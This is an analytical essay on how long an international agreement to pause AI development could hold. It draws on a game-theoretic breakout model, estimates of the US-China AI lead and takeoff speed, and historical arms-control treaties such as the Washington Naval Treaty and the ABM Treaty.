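The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but only by reducing each country's payoff by 1.8, which would make the pause worth less than the race. The proposed 36-month pause therefore fails about halfway through, even though neither side has cheated and the leader has the same lead as when it signed.

The threat to restart must also be believable. After inspectors report a breakout, the honest country gets 1.0 by joining the race and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it restarts. Even when all the conditions hold, both countries race if each expects the other to, as A and B did.

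### Most breakouts would still succeed

Monitoring can be just strong enough to deter a breakout and still be unlikely to stop one. At the start of the pause, the detection rate is 0.0319 a month, so inspectors need 31 months on average to uncover a breakout, which takes only 12 months to succeed. They catch 32% of breakouts in time. The agreement still holds because breaking out offers a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0, which is no better on average than the certain 2.5 from complying. The same calculation set the limit at one half in the simpler game between A and B.

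This safety is fragile because it depends on both governments weighing average outcomes, as Gan assumes, and on each knowing the other's payoffs. A rival that valued control slightly more than expected would break out and probably win.

With these numbers, governments that wanted better odds could not get them. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to one half would require a window of 12.5 months at the most intense monitoring they would accept, but the window is only 12 months even on the first day. Holding it to 5% would require a window of 54 months. Alternatively, monitoring would have to cost about 6 a unit instead of 27, and even that would be enough only at the start.

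### What moves the closing date

The table gives the last month in which the agreement can hold, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Leader needs 1 month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months, not 6 | 10.9 |
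| Takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, six months behind | Cannot start |
| Equal rivals, a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, an 18-month head start is decisive | 22.8 |

Each month that restarting takes shortens the response window by a month. In the imagined agreement between A and B, restarting took four months, so under Gan's catch-up times the agreement would hold only until about month 4.

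The length of takeoff hardly seems to matter, but the test is narrow. When Gan doubles takeoff to 36 months, he refits the simulation so that the follower is still six months behind and still needs 12 months to catch up. The test therefore doesn't show what happens if a faster takeoff also shortens the catch-up time, which is the main reason to worry about takeoff speed. A longer takeoff does make the pause less protective. After a compliant 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10.3% with the 36-month takeoff and 2.3% with the 18-month one.

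A pause is harder to sustain between similar rivals. Suppose the follower trails by the same six months but has as much compute as the leader. On the first day of the pause, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the two countries would have to pay for about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

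If two countries are exactly level when they stop, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so catch-up time is no longer a meaningful measure. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan measures that lead by how far a full-speed programme gets in a given number of months from the start of takeoff. If six months of such progress is decisive, the agreement can never start, and if it takes nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7.

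Uneven stakes hurt whichever country expects to do worse in a race. If the leader would win 60% of control, the follower gains so little from cooperating that the agreement ends at month 2.9. Giving the follower 55% extends the agreement to month 25.7.

Matched safety research lengthens the agreement because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. It doesn't make a breakout more attractive, because Gan assumes that a country that cheats loses the benefit of the shared programme. The size of the effect is doubtful, however. In the simulation, matching the follower's safety research to the leader's cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game and gets 6.8%, which turns a reduction of 0.7 percentage points into one of 3.2. Each point adds about two months, so the simulated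 reduction on its own would add about a month and a half, not the 6.6 months in the table.

The game also assumes a lower risk than the simulation that produced the catch-up times. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the game, but 80% in the simulation when two countries race from the start. At 80%, the leader's threat to restart is not credible. Its half of the control is worth 2, so with a 20% chance of survival, joining the race brings an expected 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 that racing costs over waiting. The follower can work this out too, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

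Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat to race becomes believable at month 6.1. But the same research also makes a breakout more attractive, and the agreement can no longer hold after month 10.4, when the follower would still need about nine months to catch up. If two countries signed on the first day, only goodwill would prevent a breakout for the first six months.

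The pause still fails if AI is less dangerous. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the two carries 28%, and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But a pause then has so little benefit that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost. For this pause to work, AI has to be dangerous enough that both countries want to pause, but safe enough that either would still race if the other cheated.

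### A pause too short to cheat in

The 31.8 months in the table come from a different mechanism. The leader keeps its lead if it is free to restart before the follower draws level, which happens when it has answered a detected breakout or when the pause ends, whichever comes first. With monitoring at half price, the agreement holds until 4.2 of the 36 months remain. From then on, the follower needs more time to catch up than is left in the pause, so a breakout fails even if nobody notices it.

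By the same reasoning, a pause of just under 12 months would, on these numbers, need no inspectors at any point to protect the leader from being overtaken, because it would end before a rival could take the lead by cheating. This advantage of short terms does not depend on the danger fading.

It has drawbacks. A leader deceived for 11 months would restart with very little of its lead left. It would also have to restart, or inspect the follower's programme, before agreeing to another term. If it renewed without doing either, the successive terms would amount to one long pause for a follower that had cheated since the first month. The longest term that gives this protection also gets shorter as compute grows. After a first term of 12 months, the next could last about 8.6 months and the one after that about six and a half. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, even the first term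 would have to be shorter than 4.4 months.

A mutual pause that short may also add little to what the leader could achieve alone. In the simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27%. The leader can pause alone for the first year because the follower needs the whole year to catch up, so a mutual promise matters mainly after that. The chance falls to 7% with a mutual pause of 24 months, 2.3% with 36 months, and 1.5% with 48 months.

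So the gains from keeping the agreement come early, and the fourth year adds less than one percentage point. The gains also depend on the assumption that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger for both, for example by helping to defend the other. If the follower must also go through its own dangerous takeoff, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month mutual pause is 79%, almost as high as in an unrestricted race under the original assumption.

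### Restarting with more compute

Under Gan's equations, the compute overhang speeds up development when a pause ends. A leader that pauses for 36 months and then returns to full speed gets through 18 months' worth of development in 3.6 months, completing takeoff at month 39.6. The same development takes 6.5 months after a 24-month pause and 11.2 months after a 12-month pause. If a commitment simply expires, both countries therefore face a much faster race than the one they postponed.

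Whether they have to run it that fast depends on how much of their compute they put into research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single AI company, shows that a company can follow its original path exactly, only later. At full speed, the company gives half its compute to research on more capable AI. Its compute quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it can get the same amount of research compute from one eighth of the total and reach every milestone exactly 12 months late. The share falls to 1/32 after a two-year delay and 1/128 after three.

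In the companion paper's main example, a company spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then repeats its original path with one eighth of its compute and keeps the other seven eighths on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. But customers get no service until month 30. Gan estimates that customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

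A treaty can therefore end a pause in stages. On the last day of the term, the limit on research could rise from zero to the share that restores the old pace, and a later decision could raise it further. The two countries would then be roughly where they were when the pause began, but with another year of safety knowledge.

The difficulty is verifying the share. A company that secretly raised it from one eighth back to one half would double its research speed without installing new chips. Gan notes that outsiders can detect compute and tell training from everyday use, but find it harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company could therefore hide much capabilities research in the seven eighths of its compute officially doing safety work. The companion paper also assumes that the company obeys and represents the foreign rival only as a deadline, so it leaves open whether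 two rivals would respect such limits after a pause.

Companies are unlikely to hold back on their own. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another companion paper, Gan (2026) models competition within one country and calculates that three competing companies would get through takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

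Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the very start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in the scenario, because the company spends the extra year with a fairly weak system and then passes through the more dangerous levels quickly after the restart. A pause that starts after month 12.8, when the system on hold is already dangerous, raises the risk. These results depend on an assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that the danger of each step forward depends on its size and not on its speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the overhang could make even an early pause raise the risk.

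### What the dates depend on

The month 18.9 result depends on several choices that no evidence supports. Gan says that nothing guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the monitoring cost is illustrative too. That cost counts only resources, so the game omits the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres. The game also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that both countries see what they find, and that a restart fully restores the honest country's chances.

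The biggest modelling choice is how to define a decisive advantage. In the game, a follower wins by passing the stationary leader. But in the simulation, if a follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader and still loses the race to the end of takeoff. Once ahead, it has nobody to copy, and the leader restarts and overtakes it. Such a breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm to the leader's position, perhaps by sabotaging its data centres.

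If a decisive advantage requires completing takeoff first, cheating by the leader becomes the greater worry, because the leader starts closer to finishing and has more compute. The follower's response window would then be the time the leader needs to complete takeoff, which starts at 18 months and falls as compute grows. With the same payoffs and monitoring cost, the formula for equal rivals implies that the agreement would hold until month 22.8. The agreement would still break down eventually, but the fear of China overtaking an American pause would no longer determine when.

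The game also covers only one review, a single round of decisions at one date. Gan evaluates different dates separately, with the same four payoffs each time, and leaves out renewal and renegotiation. But the 2.5 for a mutual pause is the value of pausing until the end. Two governments that did the same arithmetic at signing would foresee that inspections stop being worth their cost around month 19, so they would value the pause at less than 2.5 from the first day. They would then be willing to pay less for monitoring and be more tempted to cheat, so the agreement would end earlier. However, the prospect of renewal may support cooperation, and inspections may become cheaper. Gan expects such omissions to work in both directions.

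### Race models without a calendar

Other models of the AI race have less to say about how long a promise should last. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, have two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Let *P*₁ be the prize for reaching it first, *P*₂ the payoff for coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*, for the added risk of disaster. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

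(½ − *x*)(*P*₁ − *P*₂) > *c*.

With prizes of 10 and 2 and a 20% chance that the careful country wins, the left-hand side is 2.4. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. If the cost is 3, mutual care is also stable, but each country must still convince the other that it will be careful.

A second version of the model runs over a series of rounds. AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and in rounds when it doesn't arrive, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. When the first version is a prisoner's dilemma, a permanent commitment to care is stable only if a careful country earns more before AGI arrives than it would by accelerating alone. In the example with a shared cost of 1, the difference has to be at least 0.07 a round if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, and at least 1.4 if the chance is 50%. An accelerating country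 would normally expect to have better products to sell, so careful development would need some compensating reward.

The model's rounds have no dates, and conditions are the same in every round. Compute doesn't grow, neither country catches up, and the temptation to accelerate stays constant, so there is never a point at which a promise could safely lapse. Abraham and colleagues list a probability of AGI that changes over time as a possible extension. In a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, as Gan describes it, countries choose how much safety to adopt when they have different information about each other's capabilities, and risk depends on that uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. Gan instead tracks capability, diffusion and safety knowledge through calendar time.

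## Estimates of leads, catch-up time and takeoff speed

Gan's 18.9-month pause is based on a six-month lead, a 12-month catch-up time and an 18-month takeoff. Several groups have measured the lead, but the catch-up time is an extrapolation and the takeoff length is a guess, since no takeoff has happened yet.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates define the American lead as the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

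In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method, borrowed from exam marking, assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), and picks the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro would therefore have about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

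DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only two months behind, and the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics contest, but they scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favored American companies. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing the test, because a much stronger model may score only three points higher when both get nearly everything right.

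The best evidence that China had caught up came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, but most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test can't show which model is most capable.

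*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (blogger scaling01, 2026) measures K3's lag on two indices. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, which adjusts for test difficulty. The Artificial Analysis index also implied that China would overtake the United States in late 2027. By late November that looked unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had since changed its scoring, which explains part of the drop. Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between a recent pair of models, and expects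 the gap to reach nine months if China loses access to rented chips and to American models it can copy.

All these figures date models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The two months are one writer's estimate, but release dates probably do understate the American lead.

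### How long a halted leader would stay ahead

A government that halts needs to know how long its rival would take to reach a fixed target, which depends on the rival's future speed. Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (summer 2026). It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch a halted United States. The catch-up time is longer than the lead because of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and China's use of algorithms that Americans discovered.

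The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, approached the same dependence through compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead if capability grows with compute as it has in the past. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead. By that rule, an American company that gave up half its compute would lose only about three months, although the rule is based on a period when nobody was holding back.

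Neither calculation gives the time to catch a leader that has stopped, but scaling01's forecast comes close. It takes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as a fixed target and extends the trend in Chinese models' scores on Epoch's index until they match it. They do so 11 months after its release, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. If Moonshot stays on its own faster trend, it reaches that score on 23 December 2026. Catching a leader that had halted could take longer, because Chinese companies could not learn from newer American models in the meantime, as they can now.

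The catch-up time could also be shorter. Gan's 12-month estimate assumes research worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute, but IFP's ratio implies about 6% if both countries devote the same share of their compute to research. Putting 6% into the simple version of Gan's formula, with everything else unchanged, cuts the catch-up time to a little over eight months. A state that decided to break out would also pool its companies' chips, which no trend line reflects.

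| Estimate | Months | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, Epoch AI | 7 (4 to 14) | When US models had the same index score | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Lead, CAISI | 8 | Capability fitted to public and private tests | April 2026 |
| Lead, scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Kimi K3 placed among older US models on Epoch's index | July 2026 |
| Lead if China could not learn from US models, ChinaTalk | 13 to 14 | Ratio of compute, plus judgement | Late 2026 |
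| Time to reach a fixed US model, scaling01 | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) | Extended Chinese trend | July 2026 |
| Time to catch a halted US, AI Futures Project | About 12 | Judgement | Summer 2026 |

How much China can still learn from American models was changing quickly in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic's early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that hiding the reasoning will be enough, especially for programming. A customer who uses Claude to write software can see every file it edits and every test it runs, and a Chinese company can train on those actions without the reasoning behind them. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

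Anyone who lacks compute must build it, and construction times are easier to estimate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch's figures that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. The paper bases a notice period on these figures. Construction times limit an outsider who wants to join the race or a signatory that wants a hidden site, but not a signatory that already has data centres full of chips serving customers, because it can start a breakout by repurposing those chips.

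### Whether takeoff has begun

The AI Futures Project chose the 18-month takeoff "for the sake of example" and describes itself as highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Its forecasters do give dates for the start of takeoff, which they define as the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median dates range from 2027 to 2030.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. IFP reads their letter as claiming, among other things, that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. The signatories can see unreleased systems, so their opinion deserves some weight. But even if automation is close, we can't infer from that how fast research will go afterwards.

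Published measurements show one clear acceleration in AI progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Progress sped up once, when people changed the training method, whereas a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should keep accelerating it. Since September 2024 the best score on the index has instead risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

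There is a hint of faster progress at Anthropic, which gains 25 points a year on scaling01's trend lines for Epoch's index, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. Much of that gap comes from Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. Without that model, Anthropic gains 18.1 points a year, which is still fast but isn't much evidence of a feedback loop.

A straight trend line so far doesn't rule out a fast takeoff later. In Gan's scenario, research goes ten times as fast with AI from the end of takeoff as with AI from the start, given the same compute, and growing compute speeds it up further. By his equations, a country going at full speed covers 10% of the distance from the start of takeoff to the end in six months, and 29% in 12. It passes the halfway mark only after 15 months, and covers the other half in the next three. For most of the first year, a government watching the trend would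 see something close to ordinary progress.

### Why a fast takeoff cuts both ways

When takeoff is short, a head start can matter for less time, so a commitment needs to cover less time. If two countries start takeoff six months apart and both run at full speed, the follower finishes 15 months after the leader starts with a nine-month takeoff, and 42 months after with a 36-month one.

But a short takeoff also makes each month of lead matter more. Under Gan's equations with the same tenfold speed-up, a follower six months behind has covered 40% of the distance when the leader finishes a 36-month takeoff, 29% for an 18-month takeoff and only 12% for a nine-month one. Inspectors who need three months to discover a breakout might be good enough for a slow takeoff but too slow to help in a fast one.

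A country that keeps the agreement until halfway through an 18-month takeoff, and then cheats at full speed, needs less than three months to finish. An agreement that allows slow progress is therefore under the most strain towards the end of its term, when other countries have the least time to respond to cheating.

### Whether a lead of months can be decisive

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. Anthropic thinks that tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It calls such a lead "enormously advantageous", which is a weaker claim than calling it decisive. As a competitor of the Chinese companies, Anthropic would also benefit from the export controls it recommends.

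Three routes could lead from one to the other. One is that a lead might compound, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The takeoff figures above show how that could work, but there is little sign of it yet, since the gap in months has stayed roughly the same since 2023. The gap has grown when measured in points on Epoch's index, because progress on the index is nearly twice as fast as it was before April 2024, so seven months of progress now equals nearly twice as many points.

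Military use is the second route. Patell and Guest (2026) report in *Demonstrating Restraint* that some people expect powerful AI to bring new "wonder weapons", devastating cyber-attacks and unusually persuasive influence operations. Cyber-attacks look like the most plausible way for a short lead to do lasting harm, because they need no factories. CAISI's tests in April also found a wide gap in hacking ability. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard challenges, and CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32%. This advantage may not last, since 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months of its completion. During those months defenders can repair software, but attackers can also plant access that remains after the gap closes.

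The third is compute. As scaling01 points out, chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how quickly they work. With a sixteenfold advantage, the United States could run 16 copies for every Chinese one of the same size. A breakout by the leader is therefore more dangerous than it would seem from the gap in time alone, and a breakout by the follower is less dangerous. If the United States halted and China passed it on every benchmark, China would still have far fewer chips for exploiting its lead, and the American government could put far more to work if it noticed.

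Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. Suppose that a rival can launch 100 warheads, and that the leader's AI has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 100 is 37%. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each warhead, and the leader could not test it against a real attack beforehand. AI might act before an attack, by finding submarines or disabling the systems that order a launch, and one success could then stop many warheads. Coates, whose work Patell and Guest cite, considers the conditions so demanding that a decisive advantage is unlikely even for a country that alone has powerful AI.

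Diffusion shortens leads too. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Theft could shorten a lead further. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after they build it. In that case racing would produce hardly any lead, and a slower programme with better security might produce a larger one.

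Deployment also takes time. An army has to buy equipment, train people and change its plans before a better model can affect a war. A data centre takes four to 12 months to build, and weapons usually take longer. Customers don't automatically choose the most advanced model either. El Financiero describes an American start-up that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, though its founder would use Anthropic's if cost were no problem.

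On this evidence, a lead of six to nine months in today's AI is not decisive. The argument that a lead could be decisive depends on takeoff, when a lead of the same length could mean a much larger gap in capability, and nobody has data from a takeoff.

Despite this doubt, an agreement may still be needed. Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with rivals who attack because they *believe* a decisive advantage is coming, so a promise may have to last as long as that fear does, even if the fear is mistaken. They also note that rivals who expect to catch up or gain strength elsewhere might see an American advantage as temporary, and so need American restraint only until the strategic situation changes. That supports a finite promise, provided the leader cannot use a temporary advantage to do something permanent, such as disarming the rival.

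A leader that promises not to exploit its power faces two problems. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change when its leaders change or when dominance comes within reach. Both problems grow with the length of the promise.

### What the estimates imply for the length of a promise

The table below combines these estimates for an agreement that lets both powers develop AI at half speed. A complete halt would need a different calculation, because it postpones takeoff without shortening it. The three takeoff lengths are assumptions, and the three delays before the second power finishes are the smallest, average and largest leads in Epoch's record. The calculation assumes the danger ends once both powers have finished takeoff, which is optimistic if the first to finish can do lasting harm during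 the delay.

All the terms are counted from the start of takeoff. If the two governments signed in January 2027, they would have to add the wait before takeoff to the term, which could be from a few months to almost four years based on the AI Futures Project's median dates.

The last two rows, calculated with Gan's equations, show how long a power that cheats halfway through would need to finish at full speed. If the agreement limits compute to what the same stage of takeoff would have had at full speed, the other side has more than twice as long to respond in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. If compute instead keeps doubling every six months while development proceeds at half speed, the resulting overhang removes that benefit, and the other side has at most about six weeks.

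| Months | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Delay before the second power finishes | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Danger period if nobody slows down | 13 | 25 | 50 |
| Term needed if both go at half speed | 22 | 43 | 86 |
| Breakout time from halfway, without extra compute | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Breakout time from halfway, with compute still growing | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

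## Arms treaties that expired or were left by notice

Nobody has data from an AI takeoff, but rival governments have limited other weapons for a fixed term or with a right to leave after giving notice. Several of those limits have ended. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, the Soviet Union ended a moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

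The length of the warning a departing state gave, divided by the time needed to build the restricted weapon, roughly measures how well the notice protected the other parties. If the ratio is one or more, the others can finish a matching weapon before the treaty stops binding the departing state, provided they may start on the day of the warning. If it is less than one, their protection also depends on the departing state needing time to build.

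### Battleships after the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals expected to decide wars at sea. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, set Japan's ceiling at 315,000 tons, three fifths of the 525,000 tons allowed to the United States and Britain each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because the deal also cut the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

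Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the signatories had six months to make surplus capital ships unfit for battle and 18 months to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, they could not start building new ones before November 1931. The London Treaty of 1930, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this holiday to the end of 1936. The pause therefore left far less of an overhang than the one in Gan's model, where both countries keep adding data centres.

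Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until 31 December 1936. The treaty would end on that date only if a party gave notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, but only after the two years were up. Japan, which wanted the same ceiling as the Americans and British, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the cut-off. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected it.

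The replacement rules let a navy lay the keel of a new capital ship 17 years after completing the old one and replace the old ship at 20. This implied a building time of about three years, but the ships that followed took longer.

| Ship | Keel laid | In service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| King George V (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 |
| North Carolina (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 |
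| Yamato (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 |

Two years' notice covered about half the time it took to build a battleship. Japan's navy had also started early, asking for designs with 18-inch guns in the autumn of 1934, before its government gave notice. It expected the Americans would not match such a ship, because a hull big enough for those guns would not fit through the Panama Canal. The Yamato displaced more than 60,000 tons, and Japan kept its size secret.

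Japan's head start didn't help it. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. The King George V was ready 72 months after Japan gave notice, the North Carolina after 75 and the Yamato after 84. From 1941 to 1944 the United States commissioned ten new battleships and Japan two. Japan's exit had lifted the treaty's limits on a rival with far more industry as well as on itself. This is decent evidence that a weaker power can lose by leaving. It is less informative about a race between equals, where three years of secret design work could matter more.

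By then battleships were no longer decisive. American carrier aircraft sank both of Japan's new battleships, in 1944 and 1945. The treaty also limited carriers, and Article XXI provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes required by new technology. But the negotiators of 1922 could not have known which ceiling would matter most, and a longer term would not have solved that problem.

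The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty in 1936, to last until the end of 1942, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan refused to sign. The treaty limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not, and the United States gave the battleship North Carolina 16-inch guns. The treaty thus let its parties respond to a country outside it without withdrawing.

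### Two days' warning in 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year, from 31 October, while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The three governments signed no treaty. Each announced its own pause, so no term bound all three, and there was no notice period or inspection.

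Eisenhower extended the American pause in nuclear testing to the end of 1959. He then declared the United States free to resume, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited the French tests as a reason for resuming its own.

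Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July 1961 to prepare to resume nuclear testing. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and exploded the first device on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including a 50-megaton explosion on 30 October that remains the largest nuclear test ever.

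The United States answered within 16 days of the Soviet announcement, but only with a small underground test. It did not resume testing in the atmosphere, where it could try out large weapons, until 25 April 1962, 238 days after the announcement. The Soviet Union had given two days' warning, less than 1% of the time the United States took to prepare. Restarting was slow partly because of the pause. In a broadcast in March 1962, Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

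In the terms used for a pause on AI, the restart time *r* grew during the moratorium, but the side that secretly planned its exit avoided that delay. Gan's base case keeps *r* at zero throughout, whereas the moratorium suggests that a government should allow for a slow restart from the day it signs.

The Soviet Union gained useful data but no decisive advantage, because the United States had roughly ten times as many warheads in 1961 and a few months' lead in testing could not change that. The American military nevertheless concluded that it had to stay prepared to test. When Kennedy signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on keeping the laboratories busy, testing underground and staying ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice,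 less than half the time the Americans had just needed to resume atmospheric tests.

### Six months' notice and two years of building

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. A country with good enough defences might strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles and stop the few that remained. Because both sides stayed exposed, each could be sure of its ability to retaliate. Of all the weapons in these treaties, missile defences come closest to offering a decisive advantage, because retaliation is the main obstacle to gaining one.

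The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date. As Finke notes, a party could leave if it judged that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It had to give six months' notice. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, and its withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. President George W. Bush's stated reason was the need to defend against terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which had signed the treaty.

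Builders started on the missile silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, within days of the treaty's end, and the first interceptor was in place in July 2004, 25 months later. The ratio of the notice period to the construction time is 6/25, or 0.24. Much of the development work was done while the treaty was still in force, so the 25 months cover only construction, just as the battleship figures leave out design.

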